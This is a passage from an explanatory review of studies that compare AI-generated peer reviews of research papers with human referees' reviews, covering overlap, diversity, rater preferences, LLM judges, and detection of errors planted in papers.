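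Liang and colleagues also invited researchers to upload their own papers and rate the feedback. Of the 308 who answered, from 110 US institutions, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, and 65.3% thought it offered, at least to some extent, perspectives that human reviewers had overlooked or underemphasised. The most quoted result is that 82.4% found it more useful than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. That figure includes the 41.9% of respondents who chose "less helpful than many, but more helpful than some". Only 20.4% rated it above human feedback. Several respondents complained that the criticism was vague and barely discussed the design of their models. The respondents had volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than most authors.

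### Comparing AI reviews with corrected human reviews

A hit rate counts a match whether or not the criticism is right, so it goes up when a model misreads a paper the same way a referee did. Deng and colleagues built CoCoReviewBench to address this problem and the fact that referees leave most possible issues unmentioned.

Deng and colleagues started from the referees' points, already sorted into 23 kinds of issue. Within each kind, they used language models to group points on the same topic. They then used the meta-reviews to remove points that had been overruled in a dispute with another referee or the authors, and kept only the longest correct version from each group. Grouping reduced 134,800 points to 115,900 groups, and filtering left 108,600 reference points. The filter catches only errors that somebody disputed, and its verdicts on disputes with authors are less reliable, as the PhD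 students' check showed.

The comparison skips any kind of issue that a paper's referees did not discuss. If no referee mentioned the statistical analysis, for example, there is no human comment to compare with an AI comment about it. When Deng and colleagues included such AI comments anyway, they found that these got systematically lower scores, which penalizes the model for issues the referees left out.

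GPT-5-Mini scored each review from 1 to 5 on the remaining kinds of issue. The "correctness" score measures agreement with the filtered human points, and "thoroughness" measures how fully the review covers them. The human baseline is one randomly chosen referee, scored against the others. The last column below compares how many kinds of issue one review raises with how many all the paper's human reviews raise together. The test used 1,300 of the 3,900 papers.

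| Reviewer | Correctness | Thoroughness | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human referee | 3.55 | 2.37 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 | 3.01 | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.69 | 2.53 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.56 | 2.49 | 73% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 3.38 | 2.65 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.30 | 2.14 | 65% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 3.47 | 2.20 | 49% |

Thirteen of the 18 models scored below the referee on correctness, two of them by only 0.01. The thirteen include all six models built specifically for reviewing, such as DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer. All four large commercial models scored above the referee. One reason for caution is that GPT-5-Mini judged all the reviews, including its own, which came second on correctness, just behind those of GPT-5.2 from the same family.

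GPT-5.2's reviews were broader and more thorough than the referee's, while OpenReviewer's were narrower and less thorough. Deng and colleagues' summary of AI reviews as broader but shallower than human ones fits Llama 3.3 well enough, but not the other two models.

Older studies compared AI and human reviews using scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. Llama 3.3 ranked first among the 18 models on both scores and GPT-5.2 ranked last, so these scores measure how much a review sounds like a referee's more than how much it agrees with the referee.

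Deng and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the points they had discarded as wrong. The gap between people and models narrowed substantially, which they take as a sign that models may also reproduce referees' mistakes.

### Points that no referee made

CoCoReviewBench avoids penalising an AI comment on an issue the human reviewers didn't raise, but it can't show whether the comment is right. If most of the points raised only by the AI are right, low overlap with human reviews is not evidence against an AI reviewer.

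Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' own referees and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked as an agent that could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, and it could make at most five points per paper. Scientists in the same subfield judged whether each point was correct, then whether it mattered and had enough evidence. When two of them rated the same point, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time.

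About a quarter of the AI points (26%) had no counterpart in any human review of the paper.

| | AI points with a human match | AI points without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Enough evidence | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Highly significant | 63.5% | 57.6% |

The percentages for significance cover only correct points, and those for evidence cover only correct points of some significance. The differences in correctness and evidence are small enough that they could be due to chance. So the objection is sound, at least for these models, because a point that no referee made was almost as likely to be correct as one that a referee made.

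Authors cannot trust every extra point, because nearly one in five was wrong or unclear, and the extra points were less often important. The models were also limited to five points, and a review that makes 36 has to include lower-priority ones. Kim and colleagues later built an automatic version of their test, in which a language model replaces the scientists and counts a point as good if it is correct, significant and well supported. Claude Opus 4.7, limited to five points, made 4.7 on average, and 71% were good. A different reviewing system running on the same model made 18.6, and 58% were good, but it covered hardly any more of the referees' good points (41% against 39%). Allowing more points can also help. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to fifteen, it made 7.4 instead of 3.6, the share of good ones stayed around 95%, and coverage of the referees' good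 points rose from 27% to 42%.

The overlap in this study also depends on whether it is measured as a share of the AI's points or of a referee's. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 points and the human reviews 8.8. For 74% of the AI points, at least one referee had made the same point, but one AI review covered only 27.1% of a given referee's points. Another referee covered 25.8%, despite making about twice as many points as the AI.

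Kim and colleagues separated the part of the paper that a point addresses from the complaint it makes. An AI review addressed the same part as 64% of a referee's points, compared with 44% for a second referee. Models and referees often object to different things in the same part of a paper.

### Differences in emphasis

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses raised in reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers into 14 themes by clustering statements with similar meanings. Human and AI reviews shared the main themes, but AI reviews more often mentioned missing baselines (existing methods that a paper should compare itself with), and human reviews more often mentioned computing cost. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 attached a recommendation to every weakness, while the referees did so for 69% of theirs. The AI reviews more often recommended new experiments or analyses, while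 the human reviews more often recommended clarification or rewording. An author can clarify a point in an afternoon, but new experiments may take weeks, so a review with 36 requests for experiments could take a long time to answer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PeerCheck*, compared human reviews of 1,920 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, ranking the words each used most. "Theoretical" came first for all three models and fifth for people, whose top four words were "methods", "results", "performance" and "experiments". They conclude that models overrate theory and neglect methods and experiments. Word counts are weak evidence for this, because "theoretical" may come from praise as easily as from criticism, and "experiments" is in the top fifteen for two of the three models. "Baseline" appears only on the human list. However, Camelo-Guerrero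 and Diaz-Rodriguez, who used newer models and compared whole statements instead of single words, found that models dwelt on baselines more than people did.

*PeerCheck* is more useful for judging how far a better prompt closes the gap between AI and human reviews. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model through a step-by-step evaluation and include keywords and example sentences from human reviews. Another version also let the model draw on human reviews of other papers through retrieval-augmented generation. Three raters scored 160 reviews of 40 papers.

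| Review | Average rating | Share rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.1 | 67% |
| Model, plain prompt | 5.4 | 32% |
| Model, revised prompt | 6.7 | 60% |
| Model, revised prompt and retrieval | 5.9 | 43% |

The revised prompt recovered most of the difference, but adding retrieval lost about half of that gain. The effect of retrieval varied by model. As Chen and colleagues added more retrieved reviews, GPT-4o's output improved, Claude's got worse and DeepSeek's went up and down. A plausible reason for the harm is that a review of another paper contains complaints specific to that paper. The shuffled reviews of Liang and colleagues show that such complaints seldom carry over.

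In several of these comparisons, AI reviews contain little discussion of novelty. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 commented on novelty 10.7 times less often than referees did, and on the implications of the research 7.3 times more often. GPT-4 also asked for more datasets, while referees asked for ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's reviews contained no specific references to earlier work, without which it is hard to challenge a claim of novelty.

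Newer models may have partly caught up. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus on 763 biotechnology preprints. The models concentrated on experimental design and statistics, and were less likely than people to question a paper's positioning or ask for more citations. However, Deng and colleagues found that when AI reviews discussed originality, those comments scored close to human ones on average. The AI reviews scored lowest for comments on clarity and on what the benchmark calls policy. These scores don't measure how often AI reviews discuss originality.

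### Similarity among AI reviews

The finding that AI reviews resemble one another comes mainly from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 position paper. It measures similarity with text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meaning and wording close together. AI reviews of the same paper were more similar to one another than human reviews were, and so were AI reviews of different papers. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1.

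Stock phrases account for some of this. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference in similarity across papers was much smaller in the real ICLR 2026 reviews, at 0.486 for reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for all the others.

Embeddings capture style as well as substance, so two reviews written in the same polished style will look alike even if they object to different things. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results. Matching the points one by one avoids most of it. Kim and colleagues compared every possible pair of points from two reviews of the same paper, and found the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs when both reviews were by AI and 3.4% when both were by humans.

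That ratio exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were half as long. Two lists of four points that share three match in 3 of 16 pairs (19%), while two lists of nine points that share three match in 3 of 81 (4%). As a share of each list, the overlap is 75% and 33%. With lists as long as those in the study, the real difference is probably nearer two or three to one, which is still large. An AI review and a human one matched in 5.1% of pairs, so adding a single AI review to human ones brings nearly as much variety as adding another referee. Replacing three referees with three AI reviews would cover 83% of the places that the referees criticised, but only 46% of the same criticisms.

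Some systems are much more repetitive than others. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports diversity scores of 0.43 for human reviews, 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained on existing reviews, and 0.31 for its own system, in which several agents search the literature and question the paper. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* found that training on AI-written reviews bunched the ratings together and made reviews of the same paper more alike, though its experiments covered only one family of models.

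Conference reviews may already be becoming less varied. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used GPT-6 Luna to extract and match the criticisms in about 299,000 ICLR reviews. The average overlap coefficient between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews still made a little over seven points each, but a third review added only 5.46 points that the other two lacked, down from 6.12. The measured overlap depends on which model does the matching, but it rose by 7 to 10 percentage points with all four models that Gusev tried on a sample.

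To see whether AI was responsible, Gusev ran an AI-text detector over the reviews. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones. Shared style can't explain much of that gap, because having a model polish or rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. When Gusev applied the detector to reviews from before ChatGPT and treated the highest-scoring 45% as flagged, the gap was close to zero or negative, so the detector isn't simply picking out referees who make common complaints. It also flagged 39.5% of the human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't prove that a model wrote the whole review.

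Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Subtracting this 3.7-point increase from the overall rise of 9.3 points leaves 5.6 points associated with flagged reviews. Some of the rise among unflagged reviews may also come from AI, because a referee can take a criticism from a model and write it in their own words, which no detector of AI text would catch.

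## Do authors and editors rate AI reviews as highly as human ones?

Authors and editors usually rate AI reviews as highly as human ones, at least when a recent model wrote them. Authors and committee members at the AAAI conference rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written half of the reviews, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 choices. Not every study found this, and readers can prefer a review that is wrong.

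### The AAAI-26 survey

Papers at the 2026 conference went through two phases. In the first, each of the 22,977 papers received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review. Senior committee members and area chairs could use all of these to decide which papers went on to the second phase. Those papers then received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to every review, including the AI one.

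Biswas and colleagues found that a standard model did not write good reviews when simply asked for one, so their system used five rounds of prompts and a self-critique. An automatic critic then graded the finished review, and a person looked into serious concerns, such as ethical problems or hints of the authors' identities. The team ran 30% of the papers through the five rounds first and checked the output by hand before processing the rest. The full chain caught more planted flaws than a single prompt did.

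Authors, referees, senior committee members and area chairs could fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI, rating their agreement with a set of statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews, and compared the average ratings for AI and human reviews. All nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows the five largest advantages of the AI reviews and their three disadvantages.

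| Criterion | AI lead over human reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
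| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors in papers and more likely to contain errors of their own. Both can be true if AI reviews make more technical claims, some right and some wrong.

Other questions covered only the AI reviews, which 53.9% of respondents found useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. They might have agreed with the second statement about a human review too, since two human referees usually share only about a third of their criticisms or fewer. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Authors were divided on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had omitted, with 34.4%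 agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

In 320 written comments, respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into concrete advice on revision. They complained most often that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length and a shallow understanding of particular fields.

Authors sent in 575 responses about the AI reviews, covering at most one in forty of those reviews. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI, positive or negative, were probably more likely to respond.

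The responses about AI and human reviews also came from different mixes of people. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, most of which came from referees. If authors rated reviews 0 on average and committee members rated them 0.5, regardless of who wrote them, pooling all the responses would put the AI reviews 0.18 points ahead without their being any better. If committee members were the harsher raters, pooling would favor the human reviews instead. An effect of this size could matter for the smaller gaps, but it could not produce a lead of 0.67. Biswas and colleagues also found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

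The label could have pushed ratings up or down. Before the pilot, 57.8% of respondents had expected AI reviews to be useful, while many of those who left comments objected in principle to AI in peer review. A review without a score is also easier for an author to like, because it can't lower the paper's average. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the pilot did not cover the human referees' own use of AI. Some of the "human" reviews may therefore have been written with AI help.

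### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, removed the label and chose unusually good human reviews. They used every eligible paper submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The sample had 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. The service asks its experts to read the whole anonymised draft and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments, without dwelling on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. King and Worthington believe people wrote all of these reviews, since many predate ChatGPT and neither the quality nor the style changed over time.

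Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice at its maximum reasoning setting. In the "matched" condition, it received the paper and the experts' instructions but had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a custom prompt and could search the web, and it ran an average of 12.4 searches per review. King and Worthington wrote the custom prompt before any judging and kept the judging criteria out of it.

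OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. It first decided, from the paper alone, which of seven areas applied (theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources), so that it would not compare comments on figures when a paper had none. It ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and rated each from 0 to 10. Because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first, GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. A judge that always picked the first review would therefore award no wins, and one that chose at random would give each side a quarter of the pairs and leave half without a winner.

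Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5, given only the reviews and not the paper, preferred the AI review every time in the overall ranking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never chose the human review in both orders. King and Worthington put the AI review ahead in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area.

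The editors' choices are more convincing because they don't depend on a language model's judgment. Three former editors of leading journals each compared the same ten randomly chosen pairs and picked the AI review 26 times out of 30 (87%), so they probably account for the low end of the range. Because all three judged the same pairs, their 30 choices carry less information than choices about 30 different pairs would. If the effective sample is close to ten, such editors might prefer the AI review anywhere from a little over half the time to nearly always.

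Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a win rate near 100% suspicious in itself, because research seldom produces effects that strong. But a win rate measures how consistent a preference is, so even a modest advantage can produce a very high win rate. If AI reviews scored one point higher on average, and the gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of half a point, they would win 98% of the time.

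Erz also reports other researchers' more specific objections that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model chose the areas of comparison, and that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington do list formal modelling and purely qualitative studies among their papers, but if there were only a few, the result may not apply to those fields. The choice of areas matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made separately. The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because an editor from outside the subfield can tell whether a review is clear, thorough and constructive but may not notice a mistaken criticism.

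Scientists from the paper's own subfield gave a less one-sided verdict in Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers. Their project page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, reports that GPT-5.2's full review matched or exceeded that of the top-rated human referee on 48.6% of papers. This is a strong result, because on a paper with three referees, a model no better than a fourth should come top only about a quarter of the time. But the best referee beat GPT-5.2 on about half the papers, whereas King and Worthington's paid experts almost never beat Claude. The newer model may explain part of the difference, as may the comparison with the best of several referees instead of a single one. The judges' expertise could explain the rest.

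### Can a language model judge reviews?

King and Worthington use an LLM judge for everything except the editors' 30 choices, and they name two ways it could favour the AI reviews. Models may prefer text that other models wrote, and they may give high marks to a review that reads fluently but is generic or poorly grounded in the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviews can receive high aggregate scores, and they recommend using several complementary measures.

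To test for the first bias, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. In another test, they compared only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both. To test for the second bias, King and Worthington checked each review's claims against the manuscript. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

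Rewriting the human reviews can remove an AI judge's preference for AI phrasing, but not its preference for reviews that emphasize the same problems it would. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both treat some routine omission as serious, GPT-5.5 will rate Claude's review higher for raising it, even if a specialist wouldn't care. King and Worthington chose a judge from another company so that the two models would "share no lineage". Mueller's study of pooled AI reviewers suggests this isn't enough, since models from different families tended to make the same mistakes.

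LLM judges seem more reliable when the question is narrow. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether two reviews made the same criticism, it usually agreed with people. But when Deng and colleagues had models decide who was right in disputes between referees and authors, PhD students often disagreed with the verdicts. Deciding which of two reviews is better is more like judging those disputes.

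*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers through repeated AI reviewing, and it takes more of its judge's standards from people. Annotators read human and AI reviews and described what separated the good from the poor. The judge scores three criteria in separate calls, so that its answer on one doesn't affect the others. To test the judge, four experts scored reviews of 100 papers on the same criteria, using the same material. The human reviews came from ICLR 2018 to 2021, before capable models could have helped write them. Erz complained that nobody compared the areas in King and Worthington's study with ones that people had drawn up, but that complaint would not apply here. Ten pairs are also a small sample for checking a judge that decided 134.

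### Comparisons at medical journals

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviews raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite at a cardiology journal. They took 40 manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, and 77 first-round human reviews. They then generated 41 AI reviews, one per manuscript plus a repeat, with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in deep-research mode. Two investigators who knew the source of each review rewrote all 118 into one template, removing bullet points, formulaic openings and other signs of AI. Two editors who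 did not know the source then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities.

| Quality | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Focus | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Balance | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Suggestions | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| Precision | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Conclusiveness | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Total (out of 14) | 13.20 | 11.35 |

Zancanaro and colleagues count five qualities on which the AI reviews scored significantly higher, leaving out politeness and understanding of the manuscript. The difference in understanding was also significant by their own threshold (P = 0.031), so the count should be six. The AI averages are so close to the maximum of 2 that better reviews could hardly have scored higher. Zancanaro and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may have recognised some AI reviews despite the rewriting. Nobody measured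 how far the two editors agreed.

In *The BMJ*'s comparison, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to cover 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, but their preliminary data come from only five submissions. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5, wrote 25 reviews, and human referees wrote 10. One experienced editor rated all the reviews on eight questions with five-point scales. The AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on average, with 4.12 against 2.70 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, 3.72 against 1.80 for comments on the writing, tables and figures, and 4.00 against 3.00 for constructiveness. These differences are large, but Alahdab and colleagues tested them as if the reviews were independent, even though all 35 concern the same five papers and one editor rated them all.

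### Why the results differ

| Papers | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Who compared them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | GPT-5, in a chain of prompts | Conference referees | Authors and committee members, who knew which was which | AI ahead on 6 of 9 criteria |
| rapidPeer | Claude Opus 4.8 | Paid experts | GPT-5.5 and three former editors, blind | AI ahead in 87–100% of pairs |
| Cardiology journal | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Journal referees | Two editors, blind | AI ahead on 5 or 6 of 7 qualities |
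| BMJ (preliminary) | Five models, including GPT-4o and o3 | Journal referees | One editor | AI ahead on 3 of 8 questions |
| *BMJ Open* | ChatGPT | Journal referees | Rajakumar and colleagues | Human reports more detailed and varied |

Better human reviewers don't seem to explain the *BMJ Open* result, because King and Worthington had the best human reviews and found the largest advantage for AI. Turner cites the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who argues that the fair comparison is with the median referee, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. Zancanaro and colleagues similarly kept every human review regardless of quality. If Claude outperforms well-paid experts, it should outperform ordinary referees by more.

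Raters in the two blinded studies favoured the AI reviews at least as clearly as respondents to the AAAI survey did, so labelling the reviews as AI-written probably did not inflate the AAAI ratings by much.

The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. King and Worthington used a 2026 model at its highest setting, whereas many earlier studies used weaker models and a plain prompt. Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap between GPT-4o-era reviews and human ones by rewriting only the prompt. A model's age doesn't fully explain its scores, though, because the old models in the preliminary BMJ data still scored well.

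The studies also measured different things. An editor who scores balance, precision and constructiveness is judging how well the review is written, whereas Rajakumar and colleagues looked at which points the reports raised. A short, balanced and polite review with a few standard criticisms would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the cardiology and *BMJ Open* results may both be right.

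### Preference and accuracy

In the cardiology study, readers rated the AI reviews nearly two points higher in total than the human ones, but the AI recommendations matched the journal's final decision about as often (68.3% against 67.5%). When each paper's reviews were combined by majority vote, the match was 71.9% for human referees, leaving out ties, and 67.5% for AI. Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI reviews "non-inferior" on this measure, but the sample is too small to show that. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 26 percentage points in the referees' favour to 17 in the models'.

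Both the human referees and the models also had an advantage in this test. The editors had the referees' reviews when they made their decisions, which should have raised the human figure. Journals have since published all 40 manuscripts, including the rejected ones, so a model in deep-research mode, which searches the web, could have come across the published article.

Verdicts also differ far more between models than the quality ratings suggest. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares initial decisions on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human referees rejected 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, and o3 and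 GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. GPT-5 also wrote the AAAI reviews, but those did not include recommendations, so the survey could not measure this leniency.

Newer models can instead be too harsh. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), Hamroun had four current models review 200 articles published that year in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews, although the articles had already passed editorial review. The rate ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest.

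King and Worthington did not study publication decisions or measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers. Their editors' preferences are good evidence that authors would welcome such reviews before submission. For a journal deciding what to publish, the choice of model could matter more than how well its reviews read.

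## Do AI reviewers find errors planted in papers?

The best AI reviewers of 2026 find roughly 60% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in papers, while some small models built for reviewing find almost none. The rate depends on the model, its instructions and how well the researchers hid the errors. The rate is much lower for mistakes that authors made themselves.

### How the tests work

Scores, overlap and preference all measure an AI review against the opinions of referees or readers, who can be wrong. When researchers plant an error in a paper, they know what is wrong and where. They take a sound paper, usually one accepted by a conference, and change a passage to introduce an error. They then have an AI reviewer write a review and check whether it identifies the error. The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of planted errors that its reviews identify.

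Most recent tests involve hundreds of altered papers, so they use a language model both to plant the errors and to judge the reviews. The model usually edits the LaTeX source that generates the PDF, so the altered paper looks like the original. The paper must also contain enough evidence to expose the error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gives the example of a "2.25× speed-up" that is changed to 2.5× in one place while the results still report 2.25×.

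### Five kinds of flaw

Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS to test the AAAI review system, with one kind of flaw for each of the system's five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 783 altered versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, planting one flaw in each version. For the evaluations round, for example, it might remove a baseline or misinterpret the data. Biswas and colleagues then compared the full system with a single prompt. An LLM judge counted a flaw as found only if the review identified it explicitly and the judge could quote the sentence identifying it.

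| Kind of flaw | Altered papers | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every kind of flaw, and most of all on story, which covers whether the paper's problem, contribution and evidence fit together. Its round on significance caught 53% of the significance flaws, but the final review included only 45%.

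Some of the misses may have been reasonable, because a reviewer loses a point even for ignoring a trivial flaw. Two people inspected 35 of the planted flaws and agreed that 22 were errors a referee should raise. They thought nine were too minor to mention and disagreed about four. Only three of the seven presentation flaws and three of the seven significance flaws were among the 22, and the system missed these two kinds most often.

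### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, set a harder task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed the central claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025, then rewrote passages to undermine one claim at a time. Each model then tried to find the errors it had planted, and Xi and colleagues discarded the ones it found, about half of those that had reached this step. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers.

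Five models then had to locate the errors. Each could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance, with a length limit to keep it from highlighting the whole paper. GPT-5 did best. Its first choice was correct for 9.0% of papers, at least one of its top three for 19.2%, and at least one of its top ten for 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the error in only 19.8% of papers, counting all its choices.

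The 39.1% on FLAWS is consistent with the 64% on SPECS, where the full system also ran on GPT-5, because FLAWS contains only errors that one model had already missed. The ranking results matter more for a busy referee. A referee who checked only GPT-5's top suggestion would find the planted error in about one paper in eleven.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) graded planted errors by how close they were to a paper's main claims, since some errors do more damage than others. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each of 257 papers into a knowledge graph, which maps the paper's claims, evidence and methods and links those that depend on each other. An error at distance 0 contradicts a main claim, while an error several links away might change an implementation detail. This produced 1,164 contradictions.

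Their own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, reads the main text three times and writes an outline, then detailed critical notes, then a review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system, but it found a smaller share as the distance grew. Each paper got four reviews, and a contradiction counted as found if any of the four caught it.

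The rival systems ran on OpenAI models, so part of that lead came from the choice of model. When Teo and colleagues used Claude in the pipeline that Liang and colleagues had built for GPT-4, the pipeline found considerably more errors, but still far fewer than the three-pass system did.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared AI-written reviews of papers with and without flaws in their research logic, such as conclusions that don't follow from the results. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

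### Models, instructions and pooling

In 2023, GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors that Liu and Shah had planted in research papers, according to *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*. Xi and colleagues add that the model did badly when simply asked to review a paper and better when asked to look for errors.

Instructions still make a large difference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions and tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

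In the most detailed comparison, which covers newer models, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, cited work or general consistency, and came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. In astrophysics, given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt with detailed checks raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%, but barely helped GPT-5.5. In machine learning, the longer prompt helped all three.

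OpenReviewer's scores agreed with human panels nearly as well as GPT-5's did, but it found 1.1% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 1.7% of those in machine learning papers. It has evidently learned what scores papers tend to get without learning to check the papers, so agreement on scores is not good evidence of careful reading.

Splitting a review into several steps can help or hurt, depending on the program. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a program that goes through the paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. Another multi-step program, 'coarse, did worse than a single prompt for all four models tested. With Grok 4.1 Fast, for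 instance, it found 12.8% of the errors, compared with 31.4% for the single prompt.

Different models miss different errors, so pooling their reviews catches more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any single system, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, and no system asked for them. A model has to know what a paper should contain to notice an omission, whereas it can find a contradiction by comparing two passages.

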